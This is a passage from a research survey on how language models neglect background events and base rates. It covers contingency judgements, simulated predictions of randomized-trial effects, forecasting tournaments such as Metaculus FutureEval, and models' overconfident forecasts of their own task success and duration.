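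A third experiment concerned superstitions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. The models read two accounts from believers. In one, the bad luck came before the supposed cause, and in the other, something else seemed to explain it. When asked how likely the outcome was given the supposed cause, GPT-4o-mini averaged 57, Claude 27 and Gemini 14. A rating above zero does not show that a model believes in the superstition, because anyone may have bad luck and the models were rating how likely the outcome was, not how much the supposed cause affected it.

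### Acting instead of watching

The models in the contingency experiments only read about other people's decisions. In some versions of the task for people, participants decide in each case whether to take the action. The 2024 paper describes this active version but does not test models on it, so these experiments cannot show whether an active role strengthens the illusion in models.

An active role also changes which evidence is available. A technician who restarts the router after every failure has no cases without a restart, so the second row of the table is empty and the technician cannot calculate ΔP. An AI agent's record of its own work may have the same gap. At first the agent simply doesn't know the baseline, but if it could easily wait five minutes before one restart and doesn't, its continued ignorance becomes a form of neglect.

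*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) studied active learning with a different task, in which people and language models had to work out which of four objects switched on a machine. When the machine needed two objects together, 69% of people who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. The language models did not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests, though GPT-5 still identified both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials of this kind. Active learning can therefore affect models and people differently, but every machine had real causes to find, so the task does not test belief that a useless action works.

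An agent can also blame its own choice for a failure caused by chance. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 current models a choice between two tools, along with a log of hundreds of past runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In the most important case, the previous run had used the better tool and failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then read the lesson and the log, and chose a tool for the next run.

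When the models were given a written lesson from the better tool's unlucky failure, they chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. When an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, they did so only 0.4% of the time, although they still knew about the failure. They could therefore compare the tools' records almost perfectly when no lesson drew their attention to one unlucky result. Lessons from a lucky success of the worse tool had almost no effect on their choices.

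In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. The lesson raised the use of the worse tool by about 4 percentage points in those tasks and by about 18 in the others, after an adjustment for how models reacted to failure and success without a lesson. The larger figure overstates the error, because without that statement a recent failure could be a sign that the tool had broken. The lesson clearly affected six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, but had little or no effect on the Claude 5.5 and GPT-6 models.

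### Later models

The contingency results come from models released in 2024. The closest later experiments use other tasks, and their results are mixed.

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) described two groups of animals to people and language models. Both groups had the same ratio of good to bad behavior, but one was described with twice as many examples. People chose a teammate from the group with fewer examples 46% of the time, GPT-5 13% and GPT-5.2 12%. When the choice was between companies to invest in, people chose the less-described one 40% of the time, GPT-5 9% and GPT-5.2 43%.

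These choices may not reflect an illusion. When two groups look equally good, it is sensible to choose the one with more evidence, and a model that always breaks ties this way will look extremely biased. GPT-5.2 still favored the larger group when its record was slightly worse (16 good behaviors out of 24, compared with 9 out of 13), but the difference is less than three percentage points, and greater certainty about the larger group might reasonably outweigh it.

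Another task in the same study deals more directly with unmentioned causes. Participants read about two possibly connected events, such as a surge in a coworker's emails before a promotion decision, and rated the connection from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". People averaged 4.34, GPT-5 5.54 and GPT-5.2 6.24. GPT-5.2 did respond to evidence, and its rating fell to 2.55 when the order of events counted against a connection. But when the evidence was ambiguous, it gave much less weight than people did to the possibility that something else explained the outcome. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the models' average rating but left it 11% above the human average.

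Models do much better when the task is a calculation. Some of Potash's questions gave them a table of counts and asked for the probability of an outcome if someone imposed a treatment. In one table about batteries, the production line affected both the treatment and the outcome. The correct method is to calculate the probability for each line, then average the results, weighted by each line's share of all batteries. Nearly all of the models' direct answers agreed with this calculation applied to their own estimates. However, the shared comparison included only five such tables, and the models could reason before answering, which the contingency task did not allow. Potash also asked for probabilities rather than ratings of how well the treatment worked, so a model could pass his test and still rate a useless treatment "quite effective".

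## Predicted effects of real interventions

The patient lists in the previous section were invented, so the researchers could set the treatment's effect to zero. For a real treatment, the best evidence of the true effect usually comes from a randomized experiment. Several research groups have asked language models to predict the results of such experiments, and comparing the predictions with the results can show whether models exaggerate an intervention's effect.

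### How randomization supplies the baseline

In a randomized experiment, chance decides who receives the intervention. Suppose a chain owns 200 shops like the one in the first section and draws lots to choose 100 that will cut their prices. The other 100, called the control group, provide the baseline. The season ends for all 200 shops, and rivals who would have cut their prices anyway do so near both groups. If the chosen shops sell 89 units on average and the control group sells 74, the effect is 15 units. Nobody has to list the background events, because they affect both groups equally, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow.

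Rivals' responses to the price cut do not cancel out in this way, because they occur only near the chosen shops. The measured effect correctly includes them.

Comparing a prediction with an experiment's result tests the model's estimate of the intervention's effect. A model could make a very inaccurate prediction of how many people will get vaccinated and still correctly predict how many more will do so if they are paid.

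### Simulated participants

In most of these studies, researchers ask the model to respond as the participants would. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 how Americans with various backgrounds would respond to the messages and questions used in survey experiments. They calculated the predicted effect by subtracting the average simulated response in the control group from the average in the treated group. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 70 experiments with nationally representative samples, 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

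In the working paper, the correlation between the predicted and real effects was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. But it systematically overestimated the size of the effects, by a factor of about two according to a 2026 commentary by the economics researcher Steve Bickley. The correlation can be high despite such errors. It would be perfect, for example, if three messages raised support for a policy by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicted 2, 4 and 8.

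The published study also includes 15 megastudies, large experiments that each test many interventions on the same outcome. Across their 606 effects, the correlations were lower, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

An agent that doubles every effect will still rank its options correctly, but it will go wrong when deciding whether an action is worthwhile. With doubled estimates, a shop owner who wants at least 12 extra units sold from a price cut would approve one that brings only 6.

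Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) found similar or greater exaggeration when they had models answer as participants in more than 150 psychology experiments. The simulated effects were about two to three times as large as the human ones, and experiments that had found no significant effect in people often produced one in the simulation.

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested GPT on 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments, which study interventions in everyday settings. For each one, GPT had to choose between the true conclusion, a version with the effect reversed, and a version with no effect. It chose correctly 78% of the time. It was almost always right about 71% of the conclusions and almost always wrong about 18%, so asking again would rarely have corrected a mistake. The researchers had removed the effect sizes, changing "Job training increases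 income by 30%" to "Job training increases income", so the test didn't measure whether GPT exaggerates the size of effects.

### Realistic responses and wrong effects

A simulation can match people's responses and still get an intervention's effect wrong. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used an experiment that tested 11 climate messages and exercises on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small models predicted each participant's responses from a personal profile. On a 100-point scale, their predictions were off by 24 to 26 points on average, about the same as the 23 to 24 points for two regressions trained on human responses. But the models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions.

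More realistic responses sometimes came with worse effect estimates. When the researchers showed the models real answers from similar participants, errors on individual responses fell, but errors on effects rose in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. On a task in which participants could earn up to eight tree plantings, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

A calculation in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's answers are too high by δ/2 for one group and too low by δ/2 for another group of the same size. The errors average to zero, but the difference between the groups is wrong by δ. The paper compares political groups, but the same arithmetic applies to treatment and control groups. If δ is 10, each group's average is off by only 5 points, which is small compared with an individual error of 25,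 but a true effect of 5 points appears to be 15.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two field trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. The table shows some of the effects in percentage points. The predictions come from models that had no further training on these or similar trials.

| | Sweden, payment | Sweden, information | Ghana, health message | Ghana, low cash | Ghana, high cash |
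|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed effect | 4.7 | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.3 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 1.7 | −0.3 | −5.5 | −3.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.2 | −0.1 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.5 | 27.3 | −34.1 | −39.2 | −36.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | −0.4 | −31.7 | −34.9 | −31.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.4 | 37.8 | −5.3 | 11.2 | 9.5 |

Only the 200-kronor payment in Sweden and the low cash incentive in Ghana had effects statistically distinguishable from zero. Three of the five models predicted that cash would make people in Ghana *less* likely to get vaccinated, so the models did not simply exaggerate the effects. GPT-4o's prediction was close for the Swedish payment, and Qwen3 32B's predictions were close for the cash incentives in Ghana, but both models may have seen the published results.

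OLMo 2 7B predicted effects in Sweden about as well as a forecast of no effect, even though its outcome forecasts were badly wrong. It predicted that about 2% of people would get vaccinated whatever they were offered, far below the real rate. These errors cancelled when one forecast was subtracted from another to estimate an effect.

Batistoni and colleagues then fine-tuned the four open models on a pilot sample of a fifth of each trial's participants. After this, more than 80% of the predicted vaccination rates were as close to the real ones as chance variation allowed. The predicted effects, however, followed those in the pilot. In the Swedish pilot, the vaccination rate was 1.6 points higher with the payment than without it. The fine-tuned models predicted effects of 1.6 to 2.8 points, but the effect among the remaining participants was 4.7 points. Over all five Swedish interventions,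 the models' typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points. Always predicting zero gave an error of 2.3 points.

These trials are too small to identify a good forecast. Even a forecaster who knew the true effects could have a typical error of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana, because of chance differences between participants. The trials can still identify a very bad forecast, such as OLMo 2 32B's for Ghana, which had a typical error of 44.5 points.

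### Human forecasters and newer models

People who forecast trial results are also too optimistic. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzes 53,298 forecasts of 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, although their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Experts in a project's field were no more accurate than other forecasters, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

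GPT-4 therefore resembles human forecasters in both respects. It might have learned its optimism from them, but the most recent evidence suggests that language models need not share it. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the preregistered plans for studies, nearly all of which were randomized experiments. The models forecast each effect directly rather than simulating participants, and they did so after extended reasoning and without internet access. All the results came out after the models' training cutoffs.

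The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Half of the forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, where a standard deviation measures how much an outcome varies between people. The model's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

The models exaggerated effects slightly, if at all. For each one-unit increase in the predicted effect, the reported effect increased by an average of 0.86 units for both Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, and 0.90 units for Claude Fable 5. If the models had doubled every effect, the figure would have been 0.5. Random errors in the forecasts would also lower the figure, so the small shortfall from 1 may not reflect exaggeration.

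Five of the six models also judged their own uncertainty well. The ranges they expected to contain the result 80% of the time did so in 75% to 83% of cases. A forecaster who considered only the intervention would probably give ranges that were too narrow.

The sample favors studies with detailed plans, whose results may be easier to predict. A few plans also described the findings of a pilot. Without the papers that had those plans, Astra's error was 0.023, still well below the 0.044 for always predicting zero.

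Vivalt's results do not show why GPT-4 exaggerated effects and the newer models hardly do. The newer models are stronger, reasoned at length, were tested on different experiments, and forecast effects instead of simulating participants. Having Astra predict the results of the same new experiments both ways would show how much of the exaggeration comes from simulating participants.

### Whether neglect explains the exaggeration

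Neglecting background events makes a forecaster overestimate an intervention's effect when those events reduce how much the intervention can change. Suppose a reminder would get 10% of people vaccinated if nothing else did, and other causes independently get 60% vaccinated. Only the remaining 40% can respond to the reminder, so it raises the rate by 0.4 × 10 = 4 percentage points. A forecaster who ignores the other causes will predict 10. When the influences are additive, as in the shop with a rival who cuts prices anyway, a forecaster can ignore the background ones and still estimate the effect correctly.

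If models exaggerate the effects of interventions because they neglect background events, they should exaggerate most where many people would have acted anyway, and hardly at all where almost nobody would have. The control groups in existing archives of experiments already contain the data needed to check this. Neglecting background events cannot make a useless reminder look useful, because a reminder that persuades nobody has no effect whether or not the forecaster remembers the other causes. So this neglect does not easily explain why Cui, Li and Zhou's simulations found significant effects where the original experiments had not. The exception would be interventions that failed only because people were already doing what they recommended.

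A better explanation for those results is that the simulated people vary too little. Researchers often standardize an effect by dividing it by the standard deviation of the responses. Suppose a message raises support by 2 points on a 100-point scale, with 200 people in each group. If real people's answers have a standard deviation of 20, the standardized effect is 0.1, which is not statistically significant. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of only 8, the same 2-point change gives a standardized effect of 0.25, which is significant. The model then overestimates the standardized effect even though it predicted the change in support correctly.

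This explanation cannot account for errors measured in raw points. Li and Ji measured effects in raw points, and GPT-4o-mini still overestimated how much the interventions they examined most closely would change people's attitudes.

Models may also have learned from a scientific literature that favors large effects, since journals publish successes more readily than failures. Such a model could fully account for background events and still overestimate the intervention's effect. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes measuring how far the share of positive results in journals exceeds the real success rate in trial registries for each medical field. Researchers would then check whether models make larger errors in fields where the gap is wider. Vivalt's results suggest that biased publication does not make exaggeration inevitable, because the newer models presumably learned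 from much the same literature.

Prompts can also make the treatment too conspicuous. A participant in a trial may barely notice a leaflet among the day's other mail, whereas in a short prompt the leaflet may be the only event mentioned. Batistoni and colleagues found a sign of this in models they fine-tuned on other vaccination studies. For three of the four models, the wording of the treatment accounted for 61% to 72% of the variation in predictions, compared with 0.2% of the variation in what people did. The comparison is not quite fair, because the models gave probabilities, while people's yes-or-no decisions vary for many reasons that no forecaster could see. But the same models' estimates of the effect of the Swedish payment ranged from −5 to 45 points.

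It is hard to tell whether the exaggeration comes from a conspicuous treatment or from neglect, because a prompt that draws all the attention to the treatment can cause neglect. But the two explanations imply different remedies. If the prompt is causing the exaggeration, describing an ordinary day around the leaflet should reduce it, much as the diary did for football fans.

Adding details can cause a different problem, as Gui and Toubia (2023) found in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, which simulated how demand for 40 products depends on price. Changing the price in the prompt also changed what the model assumed about conditions the prompt did not mention. For example, given a soft drink price of $5, a model might assume an expensive shop where every other drink costs more too. The background then changes with the treatment rather than being ignored, which randomization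 would have prevented. Specifying the other conditions in the prompt made them artificially prominent in the simulated decision. Telling the models how the experiment worked improved the results for every model tested. Vivalt's forecasters read the whole plan, which may partly explain why they did well.

The result that looks most like neglect is that GPT-4o-mini overstated the link between attitudes and actions. Among the people in Li and Ji's data, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with earning trees, at 0.11, compared with 0.39 in the model's simulated responses. People who care about the climate may still be busy, tired or bored by the task, and a model that doesn't account for these obstacles will predict too often that belief leads to action.

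However, when Li and Ji reminded the model that behavior usually changes less and more slowly than attitudes, its predictions did not reliably improve. The error in the predicted effect on action fell by 2.1 points for a message about scientific consensus, hardly changed for one about social norms, and rose by 8.1 points for an exercise about participants' future selves. The model had already underestimated the effect of that exercise, and the reminder lowered its estimate further. This is what we would expect if the reminder made the model predict smaller effects in general. If it had corrected the neglect of background events, the error would have fallen in all three cases.

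Vivalt also tried prompting the models to consider a reference class of similar studies and, separately, to consider several scenarios. Either prompt might have drawn attention to neglected information, but neither consistently improved accuracy. The newer models may already have taken such information into account, and they had little exaggeration left to correct.

### Experimenters' interventions and an agent's own actions

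Even a model that forecasts trials well may neglect background events when it predicts the results of its own actions. Vivalt asked for effects relative to a control group, which prompted the model to consider the baseline. An agent about to send a customer a discount is more likely to ask whether the customer will buy, and it can answer that without considering whether the customer would have bought at full price.

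A trial also averages over hundreds or thousands of people, so one participant's illness or lucky day hardly affects the result, and a forecaster can safely ignore it. An agent often acts only once, on one customer or one server, and a single background event can then decide the outcome.

The agent is also predicting the results of its own plan, which may expose it to the planning fallacy, while a model that reads a registered study is an outside observer. If the agent compares several actions, the optimizer's curse applies too, whereas in Vivalt's study researchers had chosen the interventions before any model made a forecast.

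Researchers could use a new trial to measure how much the role and the question affect a model's predictions. In one group of sessions, they would ask the model for the effect of a payment relative to a control group. In a second, they would ask for the vaccination rate with the payment, and in a third, for the rate without it. Subtracting the third estimate from the second gives an implied effect. In a fourth, the model would act as a health agency's assistant that has just decided to offer the payment, and would predict how many additional people will get vaccinated as a result. If the estimates are accurate in the first group but too high in the fourth, an agent that forecasts trials well may still misjudge the effects of its own actions.

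## Base rates in forecasts of world events and of the agent's own success

An agent that neglected background events in all its predictions would be bad at forecasting world events. Whether a company lists its shares by March, for example, depends on markets, regulators and rivals, and a single action rarely decides it. The best AI systems now answer such questions about as well as the best people. The evidence on how well they predict their own success at a task, or how long it will take, is much less favorable.

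### Forecasting tournaments

Metaculus, a website for forecasting world events, runs a tournament series called FutureEval that compares AI forecasting programs, or bots, with ten professional human forecasters. Questions in spring 2026 included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a share listing before March 15. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. For each yes-or-no question, a team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

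The comparison uses a head-to-head score. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(p_bots / p_professionals)

where each p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. If the professionals gave it 80% and the bots 79%, the bots score about −1.3. The last column of the table converts each season's average into this form.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability equivalent to a professional 80% |
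|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | 80% |

The summer gap was 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). This result applies only to the ten best bots, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

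People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot came third (Alexander, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). An AI won for the first time that summer (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). With so few questions, luck greatly affects who comes first, so the wider standings are more informative. Bots held five of the top ten places on August 20 (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

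A separate benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the top systems may be reusing prices from betting markets. A market price already reflects what many traders know about background events, so a system that copies it does not have to think of those events itself. Metaculus prevented bots from copying its professional forecasters, but not from looking up similar questions elsewhere.

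### How much neglect these scores could hide

Questions about whether something will happen by a deadline often resolve to no, so a forecaster who assumes that nothing will change can seem accurate. The scoring rule still penalizes that assumption. Suppose each of many events has a 5% chance of happening, and a neglectful forecaster gives each one 1%. Compared with a forecaster who gives 5%, the neglectful one gains about 4 points on each event that doesn't happen and loses about 161 on each one that does, for an average loss of 4.1 points per question.

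With so few questions, a loss of that size is hard to rule out. In spring, when the two teams shared 99 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the bots' average score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals might also neglect the same events, and the comparison would not reveal that shared neglect. The results do rule out the much larger errors that the static-world assumption would cause on questions about quantities that change over time, such as a company's quarterly sales. On the 21 numeric questions in spring, the bot team scored 3.47 points above the professionals, although that is a small sample.

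### Base rates by design

Some bots' prompts include instructions to consider base rates. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus asks for the time left, the outcome if nothing changed, one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes". The prompt also includes a rough base rate for change, in the form of a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

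The prompt cannot explain the bots' recent progress, because Metaculus has used much the same wording since 2024, when the bots were far behind. The programs built around the models probably explain part of the progress. After its fall 2025 tournament, Metaculus concluded that these programs matter much more once everyone uses a leading model. But according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), ordinary chatbots are only about six months behind the specialized forecasting systems, which suggests that most of the skill is in the models.

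Metaculus also surveyed the developers of the spring bots and compared their answers with the bots' scores. Bots that explicitly estimated base rates did no better than the rest (r = 0.02, 41 bots). Those that checked similar questions or betting markets did somewhat better (r = 0.34), but none of the 33 features in the survey had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. The models may already use base rates without a separate step. Developers may also have added the step to the bots that needed it most, which would hide a real benefit. Running the same bot with and without the step would be a better test.

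### Growth that suddenly stops

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found a kind of forecast that gets worse as models become more capable. They had computer players compete in Freeciv, a strategy game about building empires, and stopped each game partway through. Language models read a description of the world at that point and forecast quantities such as each empire's treasury at several later dates. The games were new, so the models could not have seen the answers in training.

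For each quantity, a model gave five percentiles. Its 90th percentile, for example, should be a number that the true value has a 10% chance of exceeding. The researchers scored the whole distribution against the outcome, then checked whether models with higher scores on general benchmarks made better forecasts. In the table, a positive correlation means more capable models were more accurate.

| What the models forecast | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
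|---|---|
| Strategy game, shortest forecast | +0.67 |
| Strategy game, longest forecast | −0.42 |
| US measles cases, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Simulated epidemic, stopped by a health measure | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth with a similar drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases | −0.54 |
| US house prices from the end of 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflation | −0.59 |

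The reversal requires growth that speeds up and may then stop abruptly, which Merrill and colleagues call a regime change. Drops alone do not cause it, since the more capable models did better on the series that grew steadily before falling. The reversal also did not appear for influenza, whose outbreaks grow less explosively than the worst measles outbreaks.

Most of the deterioration came from the upper end of the distributions. In the game, the correlation for the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 in the shortest forecasts to −0.57 in the longest, while the correlation for the 10th percentile hardly changed. The more capable models raised their upper estimates to match the growth but left their lower estimates about where they were.

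Suppose a disease now causes 100 cases a week and the number doubles weekly. After eight weeks it would reach 25,600. A weak model's 90th percentile for that week is 400, and a strong model's is 25,600. The penalty for a 90th percentile forecast is 0.1 times the error if the forecast is too high and 0.9 times the error if it is too low.

| Cases after eight weeks | Weak model's penalty | Strong model's penalty |
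|---|---|---|
| 50 (the outbreak ends) | 35 | 2,555 |
| 25,600 (growth continues) | 22,680 | 0 |

The strong model has the lower average penalty if growth has more than a 10% chance of continuing, and the weak model does if the chance is smaller. So a very high upper estimate is not necessarily a mistake. Growth always ended in the simulated epidemics, but the models' only input was rising numbers, which gave them little basis for predicting a health measure. The researchers also chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the growth had stopped. The game and the measles records are better evidence, since the measles data included all 35 seasons with adequate records from 1928 to 1962, regardless of severity.

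The hyperinflation forecasts come closest to neglect of background events. When asked directly, models correctly identified the inflation crisis in 46 of 48 tests. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilize them, but it gave that possibility almost no weight. It followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. However, a reminder that the trend "may or may not continue" did not help on hyperinflation or COVID-19, and only partly helped on housing. Telling the models what the numbers represented improved the more capable models' COVID-19 forecasts, but it also gave them new information, including the country and start date.

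A model can have this weakness and still get excellent tournament results. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same games (+0.45), and about two thirds of the questions shared by both teams in the spring tournament were yes-or-no. But a question such as "will there be more cases than today?" barely distinguishes a forecast of 400 from one of 25,600, and an agent deciding how many hospital beds to prepare needs the number. Longer reasoning may not solve the problem, because the reversal in the game was stronger among models that reasoned before answering (−0.56).

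### Forecasting one's own success

Another kind of base rate is how often the agent itself succeeds. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports three experiments on how well models predict their own success, and every model was overconfident. In the first, models predicted whether they could solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

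In the second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. It earned $1 for completing an accepted job and lost $1 for failing. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average. A model that estimates its chance of success at 70% will keep accepting, because by that estimate each job earns an average of $0.70 − $0.30 = $0.40.

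After each accepted job, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and the whole record stayed in the prompt. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made almost no profit. Even the models that learned to decline more jobs predicted, on average, that they would succeed more than half the time. Their decisions were reasonable given their estimates, so the losses came from inaccurate estimates.

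These models had a base rate available but gave it too little weight. Their main error seems to have been in estimating their own skill. They weren't necessarily neglecting background events, because a short programming task leaves little room for outside interference.

The third experiment used longer tasks, in which models fixed problems in existing software and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models that reasoned at length did no better. A well-calibrated forecaster grows more confident on tasks that are going well and less confident on the others, but its average confidence should stay equal to the overall success rate. The models may have treated each completed step as progress and given less weight to what could still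 go wrong.

The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. Kaddour and colleagues still found the problem in 2026, in the experiments described earlier. Neither set of experiments included the GPT-6 models or the latest Claude models, whose self-assessment may have improved along with their other abilities.

### Estimating one's own task time

People usually underestimate how long their own work will take, but some language models overestimate it. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarizing a text, and then timed the models on those tasks.

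| Model | Typical estimate divided by actual time | Correlation between estimates and actual times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

The main finding, that models overestimate the time taken by a factor of four to seven, applies only to the two OpenAI models. The two small models usually underestimated it, and their estimates were not reliably related to the actual time.

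GPT-5 and GPT-4o seem to have based estimates of their own task times on how long people take. Their training text contains many statements about how long people need to write a function or summarize a report, but a model can't directly observe its own speed, which depends on hardware and server load. Both models often predicted minutes for work that took seconds. GPT-5 also seemed to judge duration by how hard a person would find the task. In 11 pairs where the task labeled harder finished sooner, it identified the slower task only twice.

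A model that learns human estimates of how long tasks take could also learn the optimism in them. Suppose people typically expect a task to take two minutes, but it takes them three. A model that repeats their estimate and finishes in 20 seconds has overestimated its own time by a factor of six, which hides the fact that it has copied the planning fallacy. Researchers could check for this by timing people on the same tasks. If the models' estimates are consistently below the human times, the models have probably learned the optimistic estimates.

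Longer jobs may reverse the error, because retries and slow tools add delays that a model does not predict. Estimates made before agentic tasks, such as debugging a multi-file project, were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10. Afterwards, GPT-4o reported that ten-minute jobs had taken 30 seconds.

If a model has no clock, not knowing how fast it works is ignorance rather than neglect. An agent that can check the time could easily time itself on a few tasks. If it has a log of its past running times and still estimates a task's duration by how long a human would take, it is neglecting a base rate.

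### Whether the skill carries over

A model's skill at forecasting world events does not guarantee accurate forecasts of its own success. In spring 2026, Metaculus ranked 65 of its own bots, which used different models with the same prompt, and bots based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first and second. In tests of self-prediction, both models were overconfident about their own coding.

The Metaculus bots, though, reasoned at length, read news summaries and followed a prompt that told them to consider the status quo, whereas the models in the first two coding experiments could not reason before estimating. A bot can also rank high among other bots without its probabilities being accurate.

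Some gap would likely remain under equal conditions, for two reasons. A model can learn from its training text how often governments fall, but not how often the model itself succeeds, because most of that text was written before the model existed. A record of its past attempts would provide this information, but the job-offer experiment shows that some models use such a record poorly. An agent's forecast about its own action also starts from a plan, as with the overrated Diplomacy plans, whereas forecasts for most tournament questions do not.

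Forecasts that depend on a condition may be harder too. An agent makes this kind of forecast about itself when it chooses an action. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Forecasters there thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters and expected gradual improvement. Vivalt's results suggest that newer models handle such questions well when they concern a researcher's planned experiment.

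Freeciv would allow a fair comparison, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times. This gives the true probability of each outcome with and without the decision. A model could then answer three questions about the same saved game:

- How likely are the Romans to hold their capital 20 turns from now?
- How likely are they to hold it if their ruler declares war this turn?
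- You are the ruler of the Romans and have decided to declare war. How likely are you to hold the capital?

If the model's forecasts are accurate until the last question, taking the role of the ruler caused the error. If they are wrong by the second, the model has trouble with conditions in general. Every version should include the same information about the neighboring empires. The researchers should also include wars that the Romans are likely to win because a neighbor is about to collapse, so that they can distinguish neglect from general overconfidence.

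For tasks such as coding, a similar test would need to separate the agent's opinion of its own skill from its attention to background events. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks when its test server is working, but according to the log, the server fails during 30% of attempts, and every failure ruins the attempt. The agent's true chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. Researchers could ask the agent to forecast its success with a reliable server and then with this one.

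| Forecaster | Reliable server | Server that fails 30% of the time | Second forecast divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80% | 56% | 0.70 |
| Overrates its skill, allows for failures | 95% | 66.5% | 0.70 |
| Judges its skill correctly, ignores failures | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Overrates its skill, ignores failures | 95% | 95% | 1.00 |

The ratio in the last column measures how much weight the agent gives to the server, regardless of how highly it rates its own skill. Asking the same model about another agent with the same log would show whether the model gives the server less weight when the work is its own.

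## Changes that happen while the agent is working

An agent that makes a bad forecast can still succeed if it corrects its plan along the way. Suppose an agent is arranging a trip. It sees that a hotel has one room left, spends ten minutes comparing flights, and then tries to book the room, but another guest has taken it in the meantime. The agent can go wrong in three ways:

- It fails to **expect** the change if it treats the room as certain to stay free.
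- It fails to **notice** the change if it never learns that the room has gone, although it received a message or could have looked again.
- It fails to **revise** its plan if it knows the room has gone but continues as before, for example by buying flights that suit only that hotel.

In forecasting, an agent neglects a change only when it fails to expect that the change might happen. Suppose a room like this has a 2% chance of being sold in any minute. The chance that it has been sold after ten minutes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and an agent that treats this as zero has neglected the other guests. If the agent checks again and books five seconds later, the chance that the room is sold in between is under 0.2%, and the agent can reasonably ignore it.

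Most tests of agents in changing environments score only what the agent did. To tell which failure caused a low score, we need to know what the agent could see at each point.

### A phone with a running clock

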